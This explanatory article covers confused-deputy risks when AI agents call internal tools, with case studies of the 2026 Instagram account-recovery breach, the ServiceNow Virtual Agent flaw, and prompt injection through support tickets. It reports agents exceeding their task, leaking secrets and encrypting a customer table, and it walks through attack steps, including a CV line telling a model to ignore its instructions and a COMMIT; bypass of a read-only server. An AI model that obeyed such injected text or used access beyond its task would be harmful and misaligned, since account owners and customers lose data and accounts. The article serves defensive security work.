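# Internal tools that become dangerous when an AI agent calls them

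## Internal tools, AI agents and the confused deputy

An internal tool is software, or an API (a set of functions that other programs can call), that a company builds for its own staff. Support desks use internal tools to look up customers and send refunds, and hospital clerks use them to pull patient records. The access rules in these tools are often loose. A company trains and supervises its employees and can dismiss them, so it relies on them to refuse improper requests and has little reason to write code for every such case.

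Companies now put AI agents in front of these tools. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. When a customer types a message, the agent operates the tool. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) argues that much real-world authorization was never written into software, because it depended on the judgment of the person between a request and the system. When an agent replaces that person, that judgment is lost, but the systems behind the agent stay the same. The result has long been known in computer security as a confused deputy, a program that someone leads to use its own rights on behalf of a person who lacks them.

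### An invented shop

Take a shop, invented for illustration, with 500,000 customers and 40 support employees. The employees work through a support API with five functions:

- `find_customer` takes a name, email address or phone number and returns the customer's record.
- `list_orders` returns a customer's orders and the status of each.
- `change_email` replaces the email address on a customer's account.
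- `issue_refund` takes an order, an amount and a card, and sends the money.
- `export_customers` returns the whole customer list as one file.

One service account gives access to all five. A service account is a login that belongs to a program and has the same rights whoever is using the program. Employees sign in to a support screen, which calls the API with that account, so the API has no record of which employee pressed the button.

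The shop now wants an agent on its website that reports order status and issues refunds of up to $100 to the original card. The agent needs two of the five functions, or three if it has to look up the customer, and it needs `issue_refund` only within those limits. But the quickest way to build it is to reuse the support screen's login, which gives it access to all five.

### Who someone is, and what they may do

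Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorization decides whether that person may do a particular thing. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication in terms of proving control of something bound to an account, such as a password, and authorizing as deciding to grant access. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, gives the example of an application with regular users and administrators. Both have logged in, but only the administrators may perform certain actions.

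When a customer signs in to the shop's website, the shop learns which account is hers. It must decide separately whether she can have $30 back on order 7730, based on whose order it is, how old it is and whether someone has already refunded it. At the support desk, code authenticated the employee, who then worked out who was on the phone and what that caller could reasonably have. The caller is the requester, the person on whose behalf an API call is made (security texts say "principal"). The old support API had no field for the requester because an employee always kept track of who that was.

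### From a message to a tool call

A language model produces text and cannot reach a database by itself. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange. In the invented shop it goes like this:

1. A signed-in customer writes that the lamp in order 7730 arrived broken and asks for $30 back.
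2. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model her message together with descriptions of the functions it can request.
3. The model returns a tool call, a request to run a named function with particular values: `issue_refund`, order 7730, $30, and the card.
4. The runtime executes the tool call by sending it to the support API with the service account's credentials.
5. The API finds the credentials valid and sends the money. The runtime passes the result back to the model, which writes a reply.

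At step 1, the shop knew who the customer was because her web session identified her. By step 4, that information is lost unless a programmer wrote code to pass it on. The API receives an order number, an amount, a card and a login that is the same for everyone. Stack Overflow compares a chat message, which doesn't identify its sender, with a direct API request, which at least includes the caller's identity.

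Engineers can intervene at two points in this sequence. They can add a policy check between steps 3 and 4, using ordinary code outside the model to allow or deny each tool call. They can also have the runtime present a delegated token at step 4 instead of using the service account. A delegated token is a credential that lets a program act for one requester, within that requester's rights.

### Hardy's compiler

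The confused deputy got its name from Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He called it "a nearly true story" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users ran it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`, and they could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also had the compiler write statistics about language feature usage to a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory, SYSX. That directory also contained the company's billing records, `(SYSX)BILL`.

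A user learned the name `(SYSX)BILL` and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing records with debugging information.

Every access check in this story worked. The operating system had one question to settle, whether this program could write to this file, and it settled it correctly. No part of the system asked whether the user could. (Hardy does not say that the user meant any harm, and the records would have been just as lost if he had typed the name out of curiosity.)

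Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access there. It could refuse to write to `(SYSX)BILL`, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one arrived. The debugging code was correct when it was written. In Hardy's account, it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler home files license, which Tymshare did for a different purpose and without changing that code. To see the danger in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

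Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources: the user who ran it and its home files license. It should have written statistics under the license and debugging output under the user's rights, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some rights covered things other than files. Hardy came to favor a design based on capability tokens, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it.

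Many retellings simplify the story. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) give the compiler write access to the billing file, and say in a footnote that the original differs but the point is the same. They are right about the theory of access control, but the original is more instructive for anyone connecting an agent to an internal tool, because nobody at Tymshare decided that the compiler should be able to write to the billing records. They wanted it to be able to write to one statistics file, and the right available to them covered a whole directory.

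### Ambient authority and a formal condition

Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from more than one source. They use the term ambient authority for what made Hardy's compiler so easy to misuse: authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone who is allowed through. For example, a program opening a file on a Unix system supplies a file name but no credential, and the attempt succeeds or fails.

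The shop's service account works this way too. The runtime attaches the same login to every tool call, so a refund for the customer's own lamp and a refund on a stranger's piano reach the API with identical credentials. A program can't tie each of its rights to a purpose if it can't distinguish between them. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) add that the risk grows when agents hold broad or long-lived permissions that go beyond the task. Removing ambient authority makes a safe deputy possible but doesn't guarantee one. Miller and colleagues point out that carrying separate keys doesn't help someone who tries them all on every door.

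A formal version of the problem appears in the work of Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) is in R when a may access b. An agent takes an action that accesses some target, in a task that an authenticated user started. The agent is a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

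In their example, a signed-in user asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The user has no permission to read the human resources database, but the agent does, for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permission to fill a request the user had no right to make. The user is properly authenticated throughout, so a stronger login would not have helped.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a second definition with four conditions: the user lacks a right over an object, the deputy has that right, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right because of that request. This definition is more useful for internal tools because it specifies both the object and the right. For example, a shop customer may read her own order but may not mark it as refunded, and a definition based only on access to the order can't distinguish between those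 two actions.

Taken literally, though, both definitions also cover calls that the deputy is supposed to make. Hardy's compiler wrote usage statistics to `(SYSX)STAT` whenever somebody ran it. If that user could not write to the file, all four conditions hold, even though Tymshare wanted the compiler to do this. Similarly, the shop's customer cannot call `issue_refund` but the agent can, and the shop has the agent so that it can issue refunds such as $30 for a broken lamp. Any useful deputy does things that its users cannot do directly. The definitions can separate good calls from bad ones only if the permissions they refer to include what the company is willing to have done for a requester, as well as what the requester may do by hand. Someone has to write these permissions down, but for many internal tools nobody has, because the employees knew them.

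### Latent capabilities

A latent capability is something a tool can do that has been harmless only because of who used it, how fast, or for what purpose. The compiler's ability to overwrite the billing records was one until a user typed the file name. The shop's `export_customers` is another. It has been in the API for years, and the marketing department occasionally asks for a fresh list, but none of the 40 people who could run it has had a reason to do so for a stranger. Three changes can make such a capability dangerous, and connecting an agent may bring all three at once.

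The first is new callers. Forty employees could run `change_email`, and each of them would have hesitated if the person asking could not name a single past order. Through a public chat window, the same code is available to 500,000 customers and anyone else who can open the page.

Agents can also make far more calls than employees, and make them faster. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, warns that the scale and range of agents' actions could increase exponentially. That word is imprecise, but the increase would be large for the shop. An employee who looks up one customer a minute sees 480 records in an eight-hour shift and would need more than 1,000 working days to see them all. An agent making 50 lookups a second would need less than three hours. Nobody wrote a limit into `find_customer` because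 employees could only look up customers as fast as they could type.

An agent can also combine functions in new ways. Changing an email address and issuing a refund are both routine. But if someone does the first and then the second on another person's account, the refund notice goes to the new address and the real customer hears nothing. Siu and colleagues list this among the problems of agents that plan in several steps, where actions that are safe individually can add up to a violation. Booth and colleagues raise a related case in which an agent reads data from several tools and the combined answer may be more sensitive than any part of it. They ask how to tell whether a user is authorized to see the whole, and leave the question open for public comment. Employees could combine functions too, but they mostly followed a few familiar sequences, whereas a model chooses the sequence anew for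 each message.

Distinguishing the three is useful because they need different remedies. A cap on lookups per hour is a good defense against someone copying the customer list, but it doesn't stop a stranger from changing one customer's email address.

### Prompt injection, and why a plain request can be enough

Much of the discussion of agent security concerns prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text or hide it in material the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score applicants. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. This can work because the model receives its instructions and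 the CV as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises assuming that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the tools.

Agents are therefore vulnerable in ways that Hardy's compiler was not. The compiler did the same thing every time, and the user's request was explicit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, that its authority passes through a chain of people and programs, and that a hostile request can arrive inside an email or a document. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) concludes that no argument for a system's security should depend on the model behaving correctly.

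However, a program can become a confused deputy without an injection. Hardy's user only put a file name where the compiler expected one. Quarkslab, a security company, showed the modern equivalent with a medical assistant it had built to be vulnerable. The assistant had a function that took a patient number and returned that patient's history. A tester signed in as patient 1, asked for another patient's history by number, and got it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the model's standing instructions limiting it to the signed-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But a web page with a hidden comment requesting patient 2's history made the assistant disclose the data again.

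Quarkslab used a small model from early 2024, so the hidden comment's success is weak evidence of how often a current model would follow one. The plain request's success hardly depended on the model, because the function accepted any patient number and the model had no instructions about whose records were off limits.

Better attack detection would not have caught that request, because its text contained no attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that models are generally not trained to question a user's authority when they receive an instruction. In the shop, real customers ask support every week to move an account to a new email address, and a thief can send the same message word for word. The two requests differ in who is signed in and whether that person owns the account, and the message contains neither fact. Strangers got into Instagram accounts this way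 in 2026, when, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), an AI-assisted recovery system sent password reset links to email addresses that had no connection to the accounts.

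## The Instagram account recovery breach of 2026

On June 5, 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, wrote to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users in the state whose accounts strangers might have entered. The letter, signed by a company lawyer, is the main account of the breach from anyone who could inspect the systems involved. Most other details come from videos and screenshots the attackers posted, and from reporters who watched them.

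### What Meta's assistant was for

Meta first announced the assistant in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), a December 4 post admitting that its support "hasn't always met expectations". The company was testing the assistant on Facebook to help people recover accounts, update settings and manage profiles. It also wrote that its systems had become better at recognizing a user's usual device and familiar locations.

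On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) released the assistant on Facebook and Instagram, promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish" and usually respond in under five seconds. The assistant's listed actions included resetting passwords, though Meta offered these actions on Facebook first and on Instagram only "in the future". Separately, Meta had begun to offer the assistant on both apps to people who could not log in, starting with "select cases in the US and Canada".

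Helping people who have lost access to their accounts is harder than serving the invented shop's customers, who have already signed in. Neither a locked-out owner nor a thief can sign in, so the assistant had to serve people whose identity was unconfirmed. The email address already on the account was one of the few things that could distinguish the two.

In the letter, Meta calls the tool High Touch Support (HTS) instead of the name used in its announcements. Reporters treat both names as referring to the same tool. The attackers' videos show them reaching the flaw through the assistant's chat window, so HTS was probably either the part of the assistant that handled account recovery or the system behind it.

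### What the attackers asked for

The attack took a few minutes of chat. Krebs on Security (2026) described most of the steps from a video on the messaging service Telegram, and Business Insider's *Hackers tricked Meta chatbot into giving access to Instagram accounts* (2026) supplied the last one:

1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home town.
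2. The attacker requested a password reset for the target's account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.
5. The attacker typed the code into the chat, and the assistant displayed an option to reset the password.

The attacker's request was as plain as a real customer's. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the attacker writes "Just link my new email address", gives the target's username and promises to send the code. Entering the code in step 4 proved only that the attacker could read mail at the address they had just given, although the step resembles a security check. According to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026), no Meta employee or contractor took part in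 the chats.

The assistant may also have checked the user's location before offering help. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) infers this from the VPN step, but Meta doesn't mention location in the letter. If Engadget is right, anyone with a VPN subscription could fake the location it checked.

Many of the attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The names they took had an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. Thieves had stolen such names for years, but TechCrunch points out that they previously had to phish the owner, take over a phone number or bribe someone at a telecom company.

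Other attackers wanted attention. Somebody posted pro-Iranian images on the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant and on the dormant account of the Obama White House. It is unclear how they got into the Obama White House account. Engadget reports that Meta confirmed that hack to the news site TMZ without explaining it, while TechCrunch reports that Meta disputed that the account was among the breach's victims. McMahon, in *Instagram AI chatbot tricked by hackers to give access to others' accounts*, quotes Meta's spokesman Andy Stone calling claims about world leaders' accounts "totally false". These statements are consistent if the attackers got into the Obama White House account some other way.

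### Whether the system added the new address to the account

Meta and the reporters differ about what the system did with the attacker's address. Meta writes that a person supplied an address "not previously associated with the account", and that the system sent a password reset link there when it should have rejected the request. Meta doesn't mention any change to the account. Krebs on Security, 404 Media and TechCrunch report that the attacker had the assistant link the address to the account before the reset. A screenshot in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* shows a third version, in which the user only asks the assistant to send a verification code to an address that isn't on the account.

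The videos are good evidence of what attackers typed but weaker evidence of what the software did, because an assistant can write that it is linking an address when the code behind it only sends a message there. Meta could check its own records, but its use of "previously" leaves unclear whether the address became associated with the account during the attack.

The answer affects whether Meta's fix works. Meta promised to verify email addresses against "existing account information" before starting any reset. If the system only sent a link to the wrong address, this check would stop the attack. But if the system first added the address to the account, the check would find a match and allow the reset, unless Meta compares the address with what was on file before the conversation began. Adding the address first would also mean that two routine functions combined to do harm, as `change_email`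 and `issue_refund` could in the shop.

### Dates and numbers

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17, 2026 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later. The entry gives a single date for the breach rather than a range. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* takes that date to be the first unauthorized access, which is the natural reading. Some people may have known of the flaw earlier. Quartz (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that it was discussed on Telegram as early as March, the month the assistant was widely released.

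The same entry lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. Several publications reported this as the number of stolen accounts, and this week in security wrote "at least 20,225". The Nebraska letter suggests that the true number is lower. Meta counted a user in Nebraska if the support tool had reset the password, the account had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorized person had probably logged in. It called the resulting 37 an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the real owners, who had used the tool to reset their own passwords. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the national total, which is reasonable because Meta presumably counted the same way everywhere.

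The count also leaves out accounts where the tool reset the password but two-factor authentication kept the attacker out. The system may therefore have sent more than 20,225 links to strangers, even if they stole fewer accounts.

ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats all 20,225 affected users as U.S. residents, but the Maine form doesn't specify a country. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million inhabitants and 67 affected users. At that rate, the United States, with 340 million inhabitants, would have about 6,700. The estimate is rough, because people with desirable usernames may cluster in other states, but it suggests that many of the 20,225 live abroad.

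### Whether two-factor authentication held

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on this protection. Some early reports contradict that. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that changing the account's email address let hackers complete two-factor authentication. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported that Jane Manchun Wong, known for reverse engineering apps, had lost a secondary account even though she had two-factor authentication turned on.

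The evidence better supports Meta's version. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers behind the Telegram video admitted their method failed on every account with a second factor, and people advertising an exploit have little reason to understate it. On June 10, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts without getting into them. This could explain why Wong also found the password changed on her main account. It doesn't explain the loss of her secondary account, but nobody can tell from her report which method the thief used. Tangermann may have mistaken the code that the assistant sent to the attacker's mailbox for a second factor.

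The protection worked because Instagram applied it at login, after the recovery tool had finished. It didn't depend on whether the assistant, or the code that sent the link, had made the right decision.

### What Meta switched off and repaired

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta disabled the tool and invalidated all the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It then put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint that required authentication, and told the users to choose new passwords. The intruders could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta wrote that it didn't know whether they had. Meta said it would fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and it began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

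Attackers disputed that the first repair had worked. Stone announced on Monday, June 1 that Meta had resolved the issue, but on Tuesday TechCrunch found more users reporting hacks and members of a Telegram channel saying the method still worked. According to Android Authority, some of these members claimed that Meta had only removed a "Get Support" button and that scripts could still reach the assistant through its API. That is technically plausible, since hiding a button doesn't close the API behind it. But the people making the claim were also selling stolen usernames, and Meta had begun sending its own password reset emails on Monday, which some users could have mistaken for new attacks. The reports don't establish whether any takeover after May 31 used the same flaw.

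Meta told Maine's attorney general that it would notify users on June 19 and that it had not offered them identity theft protection. It gave no date for a relaunch. The June coverage mentions no lawsuit or regulatory penalty over the breach.

### A software bug or a missing employee

Meta blames a bug. Its lawyer wrote that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", but that "a separate code path" failed to verify that the email address matched the one on the account. Stack Overflow accepts that a separate check failed, but argues that the missing safeguard was a support desk employee, who would have found it odd that a stranger wanted to change a celebrity's recovery email and would have refused.

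The letter is strong evidence that the comparison of addresses failed. Meta had the records, was reporting to a state official, and gained nothing by admitting that its system sent reset links to strangers. It also wrote that the system sent the link "rather than rejecting the request", so Meta evidently intended software to enforce this rule. The rule was also simple, since code can compare two email addresses without a good support worker's experience or suspicion.

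Meta's statement that the tool worked is less informative, because its meaning depends on what Meta counts as part of the tool. Earlier in the same letter, Meta places the vulnerability in the "AI-assisted account recovery system" as a whole. Hardy's compiler also worked as its programmers intended. Meta doesn't say what instructions its model had, what functions the model could call, or whether it could see the address on file. Help Net Security quotes the company's claim to be "rigorously testing each of these AI systems", but that sentence comes from a passage on content enforcement in Meta's March post, so it is poor evidence of how Meta tested account recovery.

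Meta also doesn't explain how employees handled such requests before, and Stack Overflow's explanation depends on that. If support staff had long used the same code, and had looked up the address on file before sending a link, the code's failure to compare addresses would have been a latent capability, harmless until the assistant took over. But if engineers wrote the code for the assistant, no employee had ever made the comparison for it, and the breach began as an ordinary defect in new software. Meta's wording slightly favors the second explanation, since it describes disabling the tool as "removing the vulnerable code path from production", as if nothing else used that path. But Meta also locates the check it has to fix in "the Instagram recovery entry point", which could be older and more general.

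There is little outside evidence about the staff, and much of it counts against Stack Overflow's view. TechCrunch suggests that such actions "may have previously required a human in the loop", but infers this from how sensitive they are. The users' *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Meta did nothing for people who lost accounts to hackers, because it had "decimated" its support team in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that says recovery meant weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. The complaint is one side's case in a lawsuit, and the blog gives no figures. If both are broadly right, the assistant often replaced a slow queue rather than an employee. The delay would have frustrated account owners, but it would also have slowed thieves.

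Where an employee was available, they would probably have refused some requests but might not have refused others. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecom company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also trick human support workers into giving up accounts. In its March post, Meta described a takeover that its AI had detected from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, which separately "look harmless to a person reviewing the account". Meta was promoting its own systems, but the point is plausible. A worker would easily suspect a request for a celebrity's account, as in Stack Overflow's example, but has little reason to suspect a polite request about an obscure account unless she looks up the address on file.

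Both explanations can be true, since software should have compared the addresses and failed to, and a careful employee in the same position might have caught the mismatch. But they imply different risks for the rest of the system. If the cause was a single bug, Meta can safely relaunch the tool once it has fixed that bug. If Stack Overflow is right that companies routinely leave authorization to their staff, other functions will have similar gaps, and fixing one won't reveal the others. Meta's review of its other recovery systems is a sensible precaution either way, but it covers only account recovery. In the week Meta disabled the support tool, it also launched a Business Agent that, as Stack Overflow notes, takes payments and connects to other companies' sales and support systems.

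## Listing everything an internal tool can do

Finding such gaps before connecting an agent requires a full list of what the tool can do. A reliable list comes from the code, the schemas (formal descriptions of the data a tool accepts and stores) and the rights attached to the tool's credentials. Documentation is a poor place to start because people write it to explain intended use. Someone writing a manual for Hardy's compiler would have had no reason to mention the billing records. Employees know more than the documentation covers, but mainly about the functions they use.

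### Taking the inventory

For the invented shop's support API, the work could go like this:

1. List every function the API will execute, including any that has no button on the support screen.
2. For each function, record which values the code accepts. The screen may offer only the card that paid for the order, while `issue_refund` accepts any card number.
3. Record which fields each function returns and which records it changes.
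4. List everything the service account can do in each system that accepts it, such as the customer database, whether or not any of the five functions uses that right.
5. Look up known flaws in the software behind the API.
6. For each function that changes something, note which other functions rely on what it changes.
7. Run the functions on a copy of the system filled with invented customers, and correct the list.

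The test run is worthwhile because reading alone raises many false alarms. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers 12,230 functions that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Working mainly from the functions' descriptions, the researchers judged 5,666 potentially risky. When they ran those functions, they confirmed a risky ability in 1,062. But some functions depended on outside services that the researchers couldn't control, so a function that does nothing in a test should stay on the list until someone knows why.

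Software can do part of this work. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present a toolkit that searches a server's Python code for signs of file access, network requests and command execution. It then runs the server in isolation, feeds it varied inputs and monitors what happens. A scanner of this kind looks for technical powers, however, and `change_email` would look to it like an ordinary database update. Somebody who knows the business has to recognize that changing an email address can give away an account. (Outsiders can compile part of the same list by asking the agent what it can do.)

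### Functions that nobody chose

The quickest way to give an agent a tool is to wrap the whole API. Many companies keep a machine-readable file describing each API's functions and arguments, and a converter can turn every entry in that file into a function for the agent. The shop could do this in minutes, and its agent could then call `export_customers`, although nobody had decided that visitors to the website should have the customer list. If the shop reran the converter after each change to the API, the agent would also gain every function that programmers later added for the staff.

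Ready-made connectors can be just as broad. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, warns in the setup instructions for its MCP server that "If no project is selected, all projects will be accessible." The address it displays there lists nine groups of functions, including groups for accounts and databases. A developer can narrow both settings but has to know to do so. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, says that access tends to accumulate, because developers request more rights for new features and keep the rights for features they retire.

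### Excessive agency and the ServiceNow flaw

OWASP's list of risks for language model applications calls this kind of problem excessive agency and divides it into functionality, permissions and autonomy. An agent has excessive functionality if it can call functions its task doesn't need, or functions that accept far too wide a range of values. It has excessive permissions if its credentials give it more access to other systems than the task requires. It has excessive autonomy if it can take consequential actions without anyone's approval. *MCP-38* gives the example of an email summarizer that can also send and delete messages without confirmation, which has too much of all three.

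A flaw in ServiceNow, which large organizations use to run IT support and other internal services, shows how these excesses can turn a modest weakness into a severe one. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported it on October 23, 2025. ServiceNow's Virtual Agent API lets outside programs such as Slack pass messages to a company's chatbot. Costello used it as follows:

1. He sent the API a secret that was supposed to identify a trusted program. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer.
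2. He supplied an administrator's email address. The API linked the conversation to the administrator's account without asking for a password or a second factor.
3. He named an AI agent that ServiceNow had included as an example for all customers, and told it to create a new user and make that user an administrator.
4. The agent asked for confirmation before each action. Costello couldn't see these questions, so he waited eight to ten seconds and sent "Please proceed".
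5. He reset the new user's password through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logged in.

Costello considered the risk from the first two steps alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could have posed as the administrator and asked a human support worker to create an account, but couldn't have read the worker's replies, and the worker could have refused. The example agent increased the risk because its `Create the record` function could add a record to any table, including the one that assigns administrator rights. A version limited to support tickets, for example, couldn't have made anyone an administrator, even if the system mistook the attacker for one.

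The confirmation step failed because the agent asked the requester to confirm, and the requester was the attacker. Approval limits an agent's autonomy only when it comes from someone the attacker can't impersonate.

ServiceNow changed the shared secret and removed the example agent, and had updated most hosted customers by October 30. ServiceNow describes only the impersonation in the flaw's public record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), but classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. CyberScoop reports that the company has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

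Costello warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents. He also found that an attacker could run any active agent this way, even one that nobody had deployed to a chat channel, as long as the impersonated user had the necessary permissions. An inventory therefore has to include agents the company has forgotten, and Costello recommends disabling unused agents.

### Credentials wider than their purpose

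An agent's functions may look narrow while the login they use permits much more. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe that text that is harmless when given to an isolated chatbot can be dangerous when given to an agent that can write to a database.

The security company General Analysis demonstrated the problem in 2025 with a support system built on Supabase. The system had three levels of access, according to Pomerium, which sells access control software. Customers could create only their own tickets and messages. Support employees could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. A developer's AI coding program, Cursor, connected with a key called `service_role`, which bypasses the database's rules about who may see which rows.

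An attacker wrote instructions into a support ticket. When a developer asked Cursor to show the latest open ticket, the agent read and followed the instructions. According to NHI Mgmt Group, it fetched secrets from a private table called `integration_tokens` and posted them in the ticket thread, where the attacker could read them.

Unlike in the shop, software already limited what support employees could see. Even an employee who believed the ticket couldn't have opened the secret table. The agent could, because the developer had given it a key with more access than the support staff had.

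Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responds that no customer had reported a leak of this kind and that MCP doesn't bypass the database's row-level rules. But Supabase concedes that the MCP server in the demonstration ran with higher privilege. The agent's key was exempt from the row-level rules, which still applied to everyone else.

Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and had experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous text. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It also lets users put the agent in read-only mode, confine it to one project, and choose which function groups to enable. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from posting in the ticket, but the agent could still have read the secrets and revealed them by another route. Supabase mainly advises keeping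 agents away from production data. Developers can often do this, but the shop can't, because its agent has to answer questions about real orders.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, published by the security company Trend Micro, describes a worse outcome from a similar mistake. The researchers built an agent whose only task was to read support tickets and set their priority, but they gave it a login with write access to the whole database. A ticket submitted through the public form led the agent to encrypt every email address in the customer table. The agent switched on the database's own encryption functions and used those, so the attack needed no malicious software. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket to get one that worked reliably. The agent in their published transcript ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the test is weak evidence of how often a current model would comply.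 A login that could only update ticket priorities would have prevented the encryption even if the model had complied.

Setup instructions often call for more access than a tool uses. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined the public code of 254 MCP servers that connect agents to databases. It sorted database operations into reading, writing and administration, then compared the access that each server's setup instructions called for with the operations in its code. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher class of access than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers called for complete control of the database, although 31 of those servers contained only operations that read or add records. One server's instructions recommended a superuser login, although its code only read three tables of metadata.

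The study's method could make this figure too high or too low. Some servers run whatever query the model writes, so their code alone doesn't show all the access they may need. The comparison also can't detect a server that needs to read one table but requests read access to all of them, because it counts both as reading. The figure describes what instructions recommend rather than what companies do. Live servers are hard to study because they change quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a survey that found about 640 MCP servers open to the internet in July, reports that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan were missing from the next, three days later.

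*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,438 of 2,562 MCP applications (56%) used network functions and 1,237 (48%) used system functions, such as starting other programs. These counts don't show how many applications have more access than they need, because many of them need these functions to work. For example, an application that fetches web pages needs the network.

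Overly broad credentials are also found outside agents. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measures them in ordinary serverless applications, which are made up of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. The overprivilege ratio was 3.60 when each function had its own access policy and 95.94 when one policy covered all the functions. The shop's service account resembles the single-policy arrangement.

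### Reading in bulk

Support employees normally see one customer at a time because their screen shows only one, but the function behind the screen may have no such limit. An agent could copy the shop's customer list by calling `find_customer` repeatedly, but the code may allow a faster way. If the function accepts a single letter as a name, one call could return thousands of records, and a cap on calls per hour would do little to prevent the copying. An inventory should therefore include the largest number of records that each function can return in one call.

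The list should also record the fields each tool returns. A screen may hide some of what the API sends it, such as a colleague's private note about a customer or a previous address. When an agent calls the same API, every field in the result becomes text that the model can repeat in the chat. The same problem occurs on a larger scale when a tool can retrieve whole categories of records that the task doesn't need. *MCP-38* gives the example of a connector for Salesforce, a sales database, that can retrieve any record when the task requires only records of potential sales.

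### Old bugs that no employee would trigger

Some latent capabilities are defects. A flaw in a staff tool can remain harmless for years if an employee would have to type something very strange to trigger it, but an agent may type it on a stranger's behalf.

Anthropic's reference MCP server for the Postgres database was supposed to let a model read data without changing it. For each query, the server opened a read-only transaction, ran the query and closed the transaction. But a query could contain several commands separated by semicolons. If it began with `COMMIT;`, that command ended the read-only transaction, and any commands after it ran with all the permissions of the database login.

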